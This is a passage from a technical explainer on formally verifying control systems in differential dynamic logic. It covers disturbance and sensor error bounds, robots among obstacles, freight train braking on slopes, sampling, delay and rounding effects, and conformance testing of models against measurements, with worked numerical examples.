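A disturbance that fluctuates within a cycle is not much harder to handle than a steady one. A level that rises at 0.3 litres per second for one second and at 0.1 for the next ends up where a steady 0.2 would have taken it. Mitsch and Platzer therefore replace a fluctuating disturbance with its average when they derive runtime checks from the model.

A model can also represent an error as a value chosen from an interval once per cycle, as the sensing step does here, and held constant until the next cycle. This suits a sensor reading, or a valve that is off by a steady amount. A differential inequality better describes a flow that fluctuates between controller runs.

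The form of a disturbance bound matters as much as its size. In this model, the disturbance multiplies the chosen flow. If the controller closes both valves (f = 0), the inequality becomes x′ ≤ 0 for every value of d. The model therefore excludes a worn inlet valve that lets in 0.01 litres per second, however large the engineer makes d. Mitsch and Platzer allow for leaks out of the tank, but not into it.

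Draining has a similar problem. For f = −0.5 and d = 1.1, the inequality is x′ ≤ −0.55, so the model only covers tanks that drain faster than the controller commanded and excludes a perfect valve that drains at exactly 0.5. A level that does not rise cannot overflow, so this mismatch is harmless, and replacing the upper bound f·d with the larger of f·d and 0 fixes it without changing the flow limit. But a monitor built from the original inequality might raise an alarm about a tank that is working correctly.

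The error bounds can also bring back the vacuous runs of the previous section. Suppose the same tank had a much faster controller, with ε = 0.05 seconds. At a true level of 1 and a reading of 1.05, the limit is −0.1 · 0.98/0.055, or about −1.8. The flow must be at least −1, so no flow passes the test, and the model drops the run. The real controller must still act. Opening the outflow fully would be safe, but the theorem as stated does not cover it. Adding that choice to the model as a branch without a test would cover this case.

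### A robot among moving obstacles

Mitsch and colleagues applied both ways of handling errors to a robot that drives on flat ground. They started with an ideal model and made it more realistic one step at a time, proving each version safe in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

In the simplest version the obstacles stand still. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than

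```
v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v)
```

This is the test of the corrected car controller from the previous section, rearranged.

If obstacles can move at up to V, the robot also has to allow for the distance they cover while it stops, which is V·(ε + (v + A·ε)/b). No robot can avoid every obstacle that chases it, so the theorem for moving obstacles is weaker. It guarantees only passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. An obstacle may still run into a robot that has stopped.

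Before each decision, the robot gets a measurement within Δp of its true position. The test uses this measurement, but the equations of motion use the true position, so the required distance grows by exactly Δp. The error does not build up because the model provides a fresh measurement in every cycle.

The model treats actuator error the same way, adding a step between the controller and the motion that changes the commanded acceleration within a bound, so the actual braking can differ from what the controller requested. It also lets the robot's measured speed take any value in an interval around the true speed, without assuming how likely each error is.

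A small calculation shows the effect of the steps for a robot moving at 2 m/s, with A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds. The last row accounts for weak brakes the simple way, by using a smaller b in the same formula.

| What the robot has to allow for | Distance required before accelerating |
|---|---|
| obstacles that stand still | 1.31 m |
| obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s | 2.46 m |
| also a position error of up to 0.1 m | 2.56 m |
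| also brakes that deliver only 80% (b = 1.6) | 3.10 m |

Allowing for moving obstacles adds the most to the required clearance here, and allowing for position sensor error adds the least. The 20 per cent understates the effect of the brakes, because a longer stop also gives the obstacle more time to approach. Under a stricter requirement called passive friendly safety, a robot that stops must also leave obstacles enough room to stop. For an obstacle at 1 m/s that reacts within half a second and brakes at 1 m/s², this adds another metre.

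Part of the required distance is there only to make the proof easier. Describing the robot's curved path exactly takes sines and cosines, which lead to arithmetic that no general procedure can decide. The proof therefore shows only that the robot stays inside a square around its last position, the same kind of comparison as the tank's straight line. The square is larger than the circle it replaces, so the required distance to an obstacle in the diagonal direction is up to 1.4 times as long. The excess is much greater for a robot that turns in a tight circle. In the paper's example, a robot at speed 4 goes round a circle of circumference 2 twice per control cycle and never gets more than about 0.64 from where it started, but the simple test requires a distance of 4.

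The researchers recovered some of this loss with better tests. One version measures the distance from the obstacle to the robot's actual circular path. Another checks the acceleration the robot is about to use instead of the maximum. In the example above with moving obstacles, coasting then requires 2.30 metres instead of 2.46, so a robot with 2.4 metres of space is allowed to coast, while the simpler version would make it brake fully.

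Each improvement needed its own model and proof. Mitsch and Platzer list 38 proof steps for the ideal water tank and 3,350 for an earlier version of the robot model, which has three control branches and equations of motion with no simple solution. The number of variables matters less, since the robot model has 14 and a European train model with 16 took 193 steps.

### Freight trains on hills

*Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model* (Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) verifies controllers for the equations that the US rail regulator uses for freight trains. The equations include forces from the engine, the brakes, track slope and curvature, and air and rolling resistance. Air brake force builds up gradually because the change in pressure has to travel along the train. According to the paper, earlier proofs about train motion left out at least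 two of slope, curvature, resistance and brake build-up, so their results did not apply to most real situations.

The same theorem should apply to every railway, so the proof can't assume a particular track. Kabra and colleagues represent slope and curvature as unspecified functions of the train's position and assume only bounds on their values. The controller receives the actual track map when a railway installs the controller.

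Their first controller uses nothing but worst-case constants. Let A be the engine's greatest acceleration, b the braking available immediately, and s the acceleration due to the steepest downhill slope on the railway. The train may drive freely only if

```
e − p > v·ε + (A + s)·ε²/2 + (v + (A + s)·ε)²/(2(b − s))
```

This again has the same form as the car's test, with s added to the acceleration and subtracted from the braking. The test must include slope because it can work against the brakes. Curves and air resistance only slow a train down, so the controller can ignore them and still be safe.

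Allowing for the worst-case slope can greatly increase the stopping distance a controller must leave. Each per cent of downhill slope reduces braking by about 0.1 m/s². For example, a train travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that achieve 0.4 m/s² stops within 500 metres on level track, about 570 metres on a 0.5 per cent slope and 2,000 metres on a 3 per cent slope. If one hill on the railway has a 3 per cent slope, this controller has to leave 2,000 metres everywhere, even on level track. On a 4 per cent slope the brakes could not stop the train, and the theorem's precondition, b > s, would be false.

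The next three controllers recover some of this distance by using more knowledge about the train and the track:

- *Slope and curves.* Track builders change slopes gradually, so the slope under the train now limits what the slope can be a few seconds later. There is a circle to break here, because the future slope depends on how far the train gets, and how far it gets depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues first assume the steepest slope to get a crude limit on the speed. From this they work out how much the slope can change within one cycle, and then they compute a better limit on the speed. They could repeat this, but every round makes the proof longer and gains less.
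- *Air brakes.* This controller counts on the brakes reaching full strength at a known rate. The proof has to split the motion into three cases, depending on whether the brakes have reached full strength and, if not, whether the train will stop before they do. The conservative controller needed a loop invariant of three conditions. This one needs an additional inner invariant of four formulas for braking and another of 14 for free driving.
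- *Resistance.* With air resistance included, the exact speed involves a tangent function, which again leads to undecidable arithmetic. The controller uses a polynomial approximation instead. It is a safe estimate only at speeds where the train could still accelerate, and otherwise the controller falls back on a formula that ignores resistance.

Even the improved controllers use the actual slope only for the cycle in which the train may accelerate. They still assume the steepest slope for all of the braking that follows.

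Kabra and colleagues compared the verified controller in simulation with an existing braking algorithm, which predicts the stopping point by numerical integration and then adds a safety margin. In one test, a loaded freight train enters a dip at 60 mph and has to stop before a point 7,910 feet ahead. The existing algorithm stopped the train 2,021 feet short, although the industry's target allows at most 1,000. Without its safety margin, it overshot by 9 feet. The verified controller's detailed model avoided the overshoot and stopped the train only 332 feet short.

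The simulation is good evidence about efficiency. However, it used the same equations as the proof, so it can't show whether those equations accurately describe a real train.

In another test, a train climbed a 3 per cent slope and descended the other side with locomotives too weak to hold it there. The verified controller stopped it 528 feet short of its limit, but the proof did not cover this run because the theorem requires locomotives that can hold the train. In the same study, a heavy train standing on a 3 per cent slope starts to roll when the locomotives are too weak to hold it and the air brakes have not yet built up enough force. If the limit is close ahead, the train rolls past it. No controller could prevent this once somebody has released the train there.

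### Bounds that are wrong, too wide or missing

A proof with error bounds depends on those bounds being correct rather than on the equations being exact. Some bound is necessary because, as Mitsch and Platzer put it, safety guarantees are impossible if the real system can be infinitely far from the model. But no theorem establishes that a particular sensor's error stays within the bound u. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking the bounds from the manufacturer's specification or from measurements, though estimating them well is a separate problem.

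Many specifications give only a probability that an error bound holds. Suppose a position sensor exceeds its stated error once in a million readings, and the robot takes ten readings per second. The bound then fails about once every 28 hours of driving. Most of these failures do no harm, because the obstacle is far away or the brakes are better than assumed, but the theorem no longer rules out a collision. Mitsch and colleagues note that using a probabilistic bound gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

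The freight trains show how uncertain such numbers can be. *Railway Virtual Coupling* (2023), a survey of controllers for trains that run close together without a mechanical link, describes the usual formulas for train resistance as inaccurate, because resistance varies with the speed, the train, the track and the weather. It also lists the train's mass as a significant uncertainty. By the simple calculation above, a train 10 per cent heavier than recorded needs 550 metres to stop instead of 500 with the same braking force.

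This makes the more efficient train controllers a little less attractive. The conservative controller ignores air resistance, so its theorem holds whatever the resistance coefficients are. The last controller relies on resistance to slow the train and is safe only if the coefficients are not too high. In the parameters that Kabra and colleagues use, the air drag coefficient is 0.07 in general but 0.294 for loaded cars. If someone entered 0.294 for a train whose coefficient is 0.07, the controller would rely on about four times the real air drag. This may not matter much at low speeds, but the conservative controller cannot fail this way. Platzer and Quesel similarly note that engineers have to adjust the European system's control parameters to the real dynamics of the train.

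Wider bounds make the theorem easier to trust, but they can also make the machine useless. If the tank's sensor could be off by u = 0.5, it might read 0.5 when the tank is empty, and the flow limit would then be zero. The controller might leave the tank empty forever, and the theorem would still be true.

To rule out this kind of failure for their robot, Mitsch and colleagues also proved diamond formulas showing that it can still reach a waypoint and get through an intersection. Kabra and colleagues measured efficiency by simulation instead. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023), a plain-language account of that work, emphasizes that the constants are symbols, so each railway can enter its own values and doesn't have to use those for the worst train and the steepest hill in the country.

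The hardest errors to handle are those nobody thought of, because an error can be bounded only if the model has a variable for it. For example, the robot model includes an error in the robot's own position, but its test assumes the obstacle's position is exact. An engineer who notices this can let Δp cover both errors. If nobody notices, the proof is still valid, but the robot may drive too close to the obstacle.

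Small autonomous cars have crashed while using controllers that had been verified as safe, although by a method other than differential dynamic logic. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reuses 12 neural network controllers that steer a car directly from a laser scanner's distance measurements. Ivanov and others had verified all 12 as safe for an ideal model of the scanner, but on the real car every one crashed at least some of the time. It isn't possible to tell from the crashes alone whether the scanner, the steering or the tyres caused them. The researchers then built a new model of the scanner from 115 recorded drives, so that its measurements would be closer to those of the real scanner.

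## What do sampling, delay and rounding do to the guarantee?

A disturbance bound limits how far valves, brakes and sensors stray from the ideal equations. A digital controller adds other errors because it reads the sensors only at intervals, takes time to decide, and calculates with finite precision. The tank and car models account for the intervals through ε, but their controllers decide instantly and calculate with exact real numbers.

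### Motion without time steps

The proof avoids the error that comes from simulating motion in time steps, because it never simulates anything. Simulators usually advance in small time steps. Euler's method, the simplest, keeps a car's speed constant during each step and updates it at the end. Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² and the step is 0.1 seconds. The simulated car doesn't move during the first step, because its speed at the start is zero. It moves 0.02 metres in the second step and 0.04 in the third. After 5 seconds it has travelled 24.5 metres, while a real car with this acceleration travels 2·5²/2 = 25 metres. If there is a wall at 24.8 metres, the real car has hit it by then, but the simulated car is still 0.3 metres short.

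With a step of 0.01 seconds, the simulation gives 24.95 metres, which is enough to detect this collision but not one with a wall at 24.98 metres. For any fixed step, there is some wall position at which the simulation would miss a collision. A dL proof instead uses the exact solution, here p = t², at every instant between 0 and 5 seconds.

Many differential equations have no solution that a prover can work with, but the proof can compare rates of change instead, as it did for the tank with a fluctuating flow. The corrected car has the invariant v² ≤ 2b(c − x). While the car brakes at b, both sides fall at the rate 2bv, so if the inequality holds when braking starts, it holds until the car stops. This argument needs neither a solution nor a time step. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) calls conditions of this kind differential invariants and describes them as an induction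 principle for differential equations.

Platzer also proved in 2012 that dL can reduce reasoning about continuous motion to reasoning about discrete steps. This result concerns which formulas are provable, and a proof can use steps as small as necessary. The result therefore does not bound the error of a device with a fixed step size and number format.

### Acting at the exact moment

An engineer who models motion exactly may also assume an equally exact controller, as in the repaired cruise control from the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues. Its controller stops accelerating if v = s, where s is the set speed, and its plant has one region on each side of s. The program can cross between them only by starting a new cycle at v = s, so the controller always runs at the exact moment when the car reaches the set speed. Engineers call this an event-triggered model. The theorem is true and the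 physics is right, but the evolution domain contains a hidden assumption that the computer never misses the event.

A real computer checks the speed at intervals. Suppose s = 30 m/s, A = 2 m/s², and the controller runs every 0.1 seconds. The controller may read 29.95 in one cycle and 30.15 in the next. The test v = s fails both times, so the controller never stops accelerating. With the test v ≥ s, it stops accelerating at 30.15 m/s, which is still above the 30 m/s maximum that the theorem guarantees.

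The repair is the one that the tank model uses. The plant gets a clock, and the controller has to choose an acceleration that is safe for a full cycle:

```
ctrl:   t := 0; if v + A·ε ≤ s then a := A else a := 0
plant:  { p′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε }
```

In this time-triggered model, the controller coasts at 29.95 m/s because another cycle of acceleration could take the car to 30.15. The car then never quite reaches 30, though it would with a controller that picks a = (s − v)/ε, like the tank's flow limit. The plant no longer needs two regions, because nothing special has to happen at v = s.

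Event-triggered models are still useful as a first draft because their proofs are simpler and they show whether the control idea works. If the proof fails even for a controller that never misses an event, shortening ε will not help. But a theorem about an event-triggered model gives no guarantee for a controller that runs on a schedule.

For a car that must not hit an obstacle, the event-triggered controller brakes exactly when the distance has shrunk to v²/(2b). The time-triggered controller may accelerate only if the distance is at least

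```
v·ε + A·ε²/2 + (v + A·ε)²/(2b)
```

This is the test of the corrected car of Selvaraj and colleagues. For a car at v = 20 m/s with A = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the required gap depends on ε as follows:

| Longest time between controller runs (ε) | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 0 s (event-triggered) | 40.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m |
| 0.4 s | 51.4 m |
| 1 s | 69.4 m |

Checking ten times a second adds only 2.8 metres to the distance this car needs. But ε has to be the longest interval between checks that ever occurs, not the average. A controller that normally runs every 0.1 seconds but occasionally skips three cycles while the processor is busy therefore needs the 51.4 metres all the time.

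### Decisions that take time

The modelled car, like the modelled tank, reads its sensors, decides and acts in the same instant. A real car needs time for its camera to take a picture, its software to find the obstacle in it, and its brakes to build up pressure.

If this takes 0.3 seconds, the car keeps accelerating in the meantime. The controller still uses the formula with ε = 0.1, and 42.8 metres from the obstacle it decides to accelerate. It decides to brake 0.1 seconds later, but the brakes act only after another 0.3 seconds. By then the car has covered 8.2 metres and reached 20.8 m/s. It needs 43.3 metres to stop and has 34.7, so it hits the obstacle at about 9.3 m/s, even though every decision the controller made followed the verified formula.

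The oldest example in this family of work concerns aircraft collision avoidance. Some early manoeuvres had two aircraft fly straight lines joined by instant turns, which no aircraft can make. *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* (Platzer and Clarke, 2007) studied a roundabout manoeuvre that replaces several of the instant turns with curves. Earlier verifications of the roundabout had covered only aircraft that approach each other at right angles. Platzer and Clarke's model checker, a program that searches for reachable unsafe states, found flights in which the aircraft came within about 0.0016 miles of each other, although each was supposed to keep a protected zone of 5 miles. Platzer and Clarke proposed a modified manoeuvre, but the aircraft still turn instantly when entering and leaving the circle, a problem they left to future work.

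The easiest way to allow for delay is to increase ε. In the car example, at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 seconds pass between a reading and the moment the decision from the next reading takes effect. With ε = 0.4, the formula requires 51.4 metres, which is enough. The car may still be following an older command for part of the 0.4 seconds, but no command exceeds A, and the formula assumes A throughout.

The number is then right, but the model still doesn't match the car. The model's controller reacts to the current distance, while the real controller reacts to the distance measured 0.3 seconds earlier. So the real car sometimes accelerates when the model's controller would have to brake. The argument just given shows that the car is still safe, but the theorem about the model does not cover this behavior.

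For the water tank, increasing ε does not even give a safe number. Suppose m = 1, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and the valve moves 1 second after each reading. An engineer might therefore use 3 seconds in the flow limit, so that the controller may choose at most (1 − x)/3. The tank is empty and the valve is shut at the start, and the controller always picks the maximum:

| Time of reading | Level read | Flow chosen | When this flow applies | Level at the end |
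|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0.333 | 1 s to 3 s | 0.667 |
| 2 s | 0.333 | 0.222 | 3 s to 5 s | 1.111 |

The tank overflows. The controller read 0.333 and chose a suitable flow for that level, but another 0.333 litres flowed in before the valve moved. The car was safe because its test allows for the worst command throughout the period, whereas the tank's test accounts only for the new flow and not for the old flow that continues until the valve moves.

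The remedy is to predict the level when the valve will move. If f is the current flow, that level is x + f·1, and the limit becomes (1 − x − f)/2. At 0 seconds, the controller may choose a flow of 0.5, which applies from 1 s to 3 s. At 2 seconds, it reads a level of 0.5, predicts a level of 1, and has to choose a flow of 0. The level reaches exactly 1 and stays there.

To prove this, the delay has to appear in the program. The simplest version is a controller whose choice takes effect one full cycle late. A second variable, g, stores the flow for the next cycle:

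```
ctrl:   t := 0; f := g; g := *; ?(−1 ≤ g ≤ (m − x − max(f, 0)·ε)/ε)
plant:  { t′ = 1, x′ = f & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }
```

The controller applies the stored flow and then picks the next one, subtracting the water that may still arrive in the current cycle. If the tank is draining, it subtracts nothing, because the cycle may end before the level has dropped much.

The old loop invariant, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, is no longer strong enough. A full tank with g = 0.5 satisfies it and overflows in the next cycle. The new invariant also needs x + g·ε ≤ m, which means the tank has room for the flow already chosen. If this condition holds at the start of a cycle, the level stays at or below m throughout, and the test on the new g ensures that the condition holds for the next cycle. The precondition must also guarantee it, for example by requiring g = 0 at startup.

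### Old readings of a moving obstacle

Prediction works for the tank because the controller knows its own earlier command, but a robot doesn't know what a pedestrian has done since the last measurement. The model can instead store the old reading and assume a limit on how far the true value may have moved since. *Change and Delay Contracts for Hybrid System Component Verification* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this approach to systems with several parts.

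Their main example has three components. A remote control sends speed advice to a robot, the robot follows it unless an obstacle is too close, and the obstacle moves at any speed up to S. The obstacle's component stores its position and the time before each stretch of motion, in the variables p⁻ and t⁻:

```
obstacle:  (p⁻ := p; s := *; ?(0 ≤ s ≤ S); t⁻ := t; { p′ = s, t′ = 1 })*
contract:  |p − p⁻| ≤ S·(t − t⁻)
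```

The obstacle has a delay contract, which limits how far it can have moved since the last exchange to what its top speed S allows. If S = 1.5 m/s and the last exchange was 0.1 seconds ago, the obstacle is within 0.15 metres of its last reported position. The remote control has a change contract, which limits the difference between two consecutive pieces of speed advice, however much time passes between them.

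The contract then replaces the obstacle's differential equation in the robot's proof. The engineer proves that the robot keeps clear of the obstacle's last measured position, that the obstacle obeys its contract, and that the contracts of connected components match. Theorem 1 in the paper combines these proofs into a safety proof for the whole system, and a KeYmaera X tactic automates the steps.

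The time variables are necessary because separating the components also separates their clocks. In a single model, the robot and the obstacle move for the same length of time. If the robot's proof only assumed that the obstacle jumps by up to S·ε per cycle, the robot might move for 0.02 seconds while the obstacle moved for a whole cycle. The shared time t makes both durations equal. An earlier version of the method had only fixed ranges, which are enough to show that a robot and an obstacle never collide if they stay in separate areas, but not that they can safely share a room.

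Müller and colleagues compared the method with a single proof of the whole system in four cases:

| System | Separate proofs, total | One proof |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with remote control | 189 s | 1,934 s |
| European Train Control System | 873 s | 15,306 s |
| Robot and moving obstacle | 718 s | 902 s |
| Car following another car | 753 s | 568 s |

Using separate proofs for the car-following case took longer, but the user's proof script needed only 50 steps instead of 131. The contract for this case limits the leading car's speed as well as its position. Over a time t, the car can slow down by at most B·t and speed up by at most A·t, where B is its maximum braking and A is its maximum acceleration.

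"Delay" here means the time since the last exchange of data, not the time a message takes to arrive. The model's connections are instantaneous and lossless, and error-prone transmission is listed as future work. The controllers also take no time to compute and all run at the same instant in every cycle, although the model covers every order in which they might run. The robot's evolution domain includes t − t⁻ ≤ ε, so if a message gets lost and the next one comes late, the theorem no longer applies.

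The same inequality could probably cover late messages if each message included the time of its measurement. A position that is 0.3 seconds old would then be wrong by at most 0.3·S. The clocks of the two devices would have to agree, or there would have to be a known bound on how much they differ.

### Between two readings

Suppose a monitor reads a level of 0.5 litres twice, two seconds apart. If the level can change by 1 litre per second, it may have risen to 1.5 litres after one second and then fallen back. This would violate a maximum level of m = 1, but neither reading would show it.

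The dL theorem covers the moments between controller runs, but only for the modelled tank. In the model, the flow is constant during each cycle, so if the readings at the start and end of a cycle are equal, the level didn't change in between. Readings from a real tank can't confirm that it behaved this way between them.

Taking more readings does not solve this by itself. Suppose the monitor reads the level at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, and also measures how fast it is changing. Consider this motion:

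```
x(t) = 0.5 + (64/9)·t²·(t − 1)²·(t − 2)²
```

All three readings are exactly 0.5 and all three rates are exactly zero, but after half a second the level is 1.5.

Platzer and Clarke proved that an algorithm can't reliably determine whether a motion ever enters a forbidden region if it can evaluate the motion only at chosen instants. Given a safe level that never changes, the algorithm has to stop and report "safe" after finitely many evaluations. But some polynomial matches the constant level at every one of those instants, including all the rates of change that the algorithm evaluated, and enters the forbidden region somewhere in between. The algorithm gets the same data for both motions, so it wrongly reports "safe" for the second one too. Allowing a large margin of error in the answer doesn't help, because the polynomial can overshoot by any amount.

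A known bound on the rate of change does help. If the level changes by at most 1 litre per second and readings come every 0.1 seconds, every instant is within 0.05 seconds of a reading. The level is therefore always within 0.05 litres of the nearest reading, plus the sensor error. With readings 2 seconds apart, the same bound only places the level within 1 litre of the nearest reading, which is useless for a one-litre tank. Platzer and Clarke stress that the value of the bound has to be known. If we knew only that some bound existed, we could not work out how often to take readings.

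For motion given by a differential equation, we need to know how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, because two runs that start close together may drift apart exponentially. For x′ = x, a starting difference of 1 millimetre grows to about 148 millimetres in 5 seconds, so an algorithm that computes the motion from a grid of starting points needs a very fine grid.

Platzer and Clarke also show that, without a firm bound on the rate of change, sufficiently dense readings still give the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as desired if very fast changes are improbable. This may be good enough in practice, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic, and somebody also has to justify the assumed probability distribution of fast changes.

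Mitsch and Platzer build on this result in ModelPlex, their method for checking a running system against its model. Their prediction monitor, which checks that a decision stays safe until the next cycle, assumes a bound on how far the real motion deviates from the equations. Without such a bound, monitors can still detect deviations when they take readings, and the fallback then limits the damage as early as possible but does not guarantee safety. These bounds often come from the hardware. For example, a pipe that carries at most 1 litre per second limits how fast the tank can fill, and a car's tyres limit how quickly its speed can change.

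### Real numbers on a real processor

The formulas in a dL proof are about real numbers, but a processor calculates with a limited number of digits. For example, suppose a processor keeps three decimal places and controls the usual tank with m = 1 and ε = 2. At a level of 0.333, the permitted flow is (1 − 0.333)/2 = 0.3335, which the processor rounds to 0.334. Two seconds later the level is 1.001, so the controller has overfilled the tank by a millilitre even though it used the verified formula.

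Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so the same kind of rounding error would be far too small to affect any valve or show up on any sensor. Strictly, the theorem no longer applies, but a tiny safety margin would cover the difference. Rounding matters more when numbers have few digits or when errors add up. A sensor that reports the level as an 8-bit number divides one litre into 255 steps of about 0.004 litres, and engineers can include the resulting rounding error in the sensor error u.

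Rounding errors can add up in a clock. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a clock that counts tenths of a second and cuts 0.1 off after 23 binary places loses about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours it is 0.34 seconds slow, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel almost 7 metres. The tank's clock restarts in every cycle, so this error never builds up there, but it could when one device compares another device's time stamp with its own clock.

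Mitsch and Platzer consider three ways to evaluate a formula while the system runs. Floating-point arithmetic is fast but can give a wrong answer. Exact fractions give the right answer, but the numbers can become very long. Interval arithmetic is almost as fast as floating point, and it can reject a true formula but never accepts a false one. It represents each real number by two floating-point numbers, a lower and an upper bound, and the check x ≤ m succeeds only if the upper bound for x is at most the lower bound for m.

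On the three-decimal processor, the flow limit of 0.3335 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. A requested flow passes only if it is at most 0.333, so the level reaches at most 0.999 litres. The check may reject a flow that the exact formula permits, but it never accepts one that the formula forbids.

Interval arithmetic represents each number by an interval that contains it, so it can sometimes show that one number is smaller than another, but almost never that two are equal. A check that the new level is exactly x + f·t would therefore reject nearly every reading, even if the tank matched the model perfectly. This is another reason to give the plant some tolerance, as the version with error bounds does.

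Translating the formulas can also introduce mistakes. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project description, notes that monitors from ModelPlex are not obviously executable, because they calculate with real numbers. The project proved in Isabelle/HOL that the translation to interval arithmetic is correct, as part of VeriPhy, a chain of tools that ends in machine code.

With such a check in place, the controller's own arithmetic matters much less. It can round in any way, because only its final output has to pass. But the check has to be applied to the value that actually reaches the valve. If 0.333 passes and the valve's electronics then convert it to the nearest of 255 settings, the real flow may be slightly higher. The engineer has to check the converted value or include the difference in the disturbance bound.

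Rounding is harder to ignore when the controller is a neural network, because a single decision may involve thousands of additions and multiplications. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) point out in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* that existing dL guarantees for such controllers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. They model the problem as a game in which a good Demon chooses the control actions and a bad Angel disturbs the sensing, calculation and actuation. The system is safe if Demon can always choose an action that stays safe whatever Angel does next.

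Suppose Angel may raise the tank's chosen flow by up to r. Demon must then choose a flow of at most (m − x)/ε − r. With a level of 0.333 and r = 0.0005, the highest flow Demon can safely choose is 0.333. If Angel adds the full 0.0005, the level reaches exactly 1 litre after two seconds.

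## How can a model be checked against measurements before deployment?

Error bounds, delays and braking strengths come from outside the proof, and engineers usually get them by measuring. They can also use measurements to check the model as a whole. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish verification, which shows that the model is safe, from validation, which shows that the model is adequate, so that the safety result carries over to the real system. KeYmaera X does verification, and Mitsch and Platzer call full validation "quite elusive".

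Verification can prove a property of all of a model's runs by induction because the model is a mathematical object. Validation relies on recorded runs of the real system. Even if a real tank has followed the model 100 times, the next run may not, because a valve may stick or the tank may start from a level that nobody tried. Measurements therefore can't prove that the tank fits the model, though a single run outside the model is enough to show that it doesn't.

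### Running the machine against the model

Conformance testing looks for such a run. Take the tank model with error bounds, in which the real inflow is at most 1.1 times the chosen flow and the sensor is off by at most 0.05 litres. A test has three steps:

1. Run the machine. The engineer pours exactly 0.3 litres into the tank, commands an inflow of 0.2 litres per second, and reads the level after one and two seconds.
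2. Compute which levels the model could reach from the same start with the same command. The modelled level rises by at most 0.22 litres per second, so it is at most 0.52 after one second and 0.74 after two.
3. Look for a reading outside these limits. A reading of 0.56 after one second proves nothing, because the true level may be 0.51. A reading of 0.82 after two seconds refutes the model, because the true level is then at least 0.77.

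This model has no lower limit on the rise, so a leaking tank passes the test. That is fine for a theorem about overflow.

*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) gave this procedure a formal basis. A hybrid automaton is another notation for hybrid systems, in which each mode of operation has its own differential equations. The real system is reachset conformant to the model if, for every input and at every instant, the model can reach every output the real system can.

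This is close to the condition ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*) for a real system that fits a dL model, and safety results carry over for the same reason. No weaker condition guarantees that every safety property carries over, because if the machine can reach a state that the model can't, "the system never enters this state" is true of the model but false of the machine.

An older and stricter relation, trace conformance, requires the model to reproduce each whole curve over time. Suppose a real quantity oscillates between −0.5 and 0.5, and in the model it is some constant between −1 and 1. No run of the model oscillates, so trace conformance fails. But the model could have every value the real quantity takes at the instant it takes it, so a proof that the modeled quantity never exceeds 1 also holds for the real quantity.

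In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fitted models of a simulated pendulum and quadrotor to both conformance relations. The reachable sets were nearly the same size, but the models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen curves.

The test of Roehm and colleagues never rejects a good model, provided the assumed measurement error is right. They usually can't compute the model's reachable set exactly, so they compute a somewhat larger one. They count a reading as a counter-example only if every value within the measurement error of that reading lies outside the larger set, so some bad models pass. An earlier method by Althoff and Dolan enclosed the reachable sets in boxes, which have a lot of empty space in their corners, and tighter shapes exposed more mismatches.

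A sensor that always reads 0.1 litres too low can also hide a bad model. The engineer would need a second instrument, such as a scale under the tank, to notice the error.

Choosing the inputs is harder than checking the outputs, since there are infinitely many possible inputs and testing a tank only at low flows reveals little about its behavior at high ones. Roehm and colleagues measure how much of the reachable set a group of tests covers, and use this to leave out tests that add little coverage. *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (2019), a survey by the same four researchers, compares the relations and the ways of choosing test inputs.

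Engineers have used conformance tests on different kinds of machines. Hartung, Hess and colleagues (2017) cover automated driving and wind turbines in *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models*. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) covers robots that touch objects, where the motion changes abruptly on contact, and uses a separate error set for each mode and each switch between modes. In *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, Althoff (2023) describes a software tool for such checks and says that the verification results transfer to "all previous observations" of the system. Extending those results to future runs requires a further assumption.

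### What 100 runs say about run 101

When a reading falls outside what the model allows, engineers usually add an error bound or widen an existing one. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) describes a simple way to fit the bound. The engineer subtracts the next state that the equations predict from the measured one at each time step, then takes the smallest box that contains all the differences.

Suppose an engineer runs the tank for 100 two-second cycles and records how far the level rises above the predicted level, x + f·t. The largest excess is 0.04 litres. If the model allows for this excess, the flow limit becomes (m − x − 0.04)/ε. At a level of 0.5, the maximum flow then drops from 0.25 to 0.23 litres per second.

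Predicting whether cycle 101 will stay within 0.04 requires an assumption about how the cycles relate to each other. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that every order of the cycles is equally likely. The cycle with the largest excess is then equally likely to be in any of the 101 positions, so the chance that it comes last is 1/101. Cycle 101 therefore stays within 0.04 with a probability of at least 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

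This sounds almost like a guarantee, but a safety proof needs the bound to hold in every cycle. The same shuffling argument gives the probability for longer stretches:

| Cycles that all have to stay within 0.04 | Probability |
|---|---|
| the next one | 99.0% |
| the next 10 | 90.9% |
| the next 100 | 50.0% |
| the next 1,000 | 9.1% |

A tank whose controller runs every two seconds completes 1,000 cycles in 33 minutes. The engineer would need 99,000 test cycles for a 99 per cent chance that all 1,000 stay within the largest excess seen in testing. Testing 100 cycles also does not show how large a violation would be.

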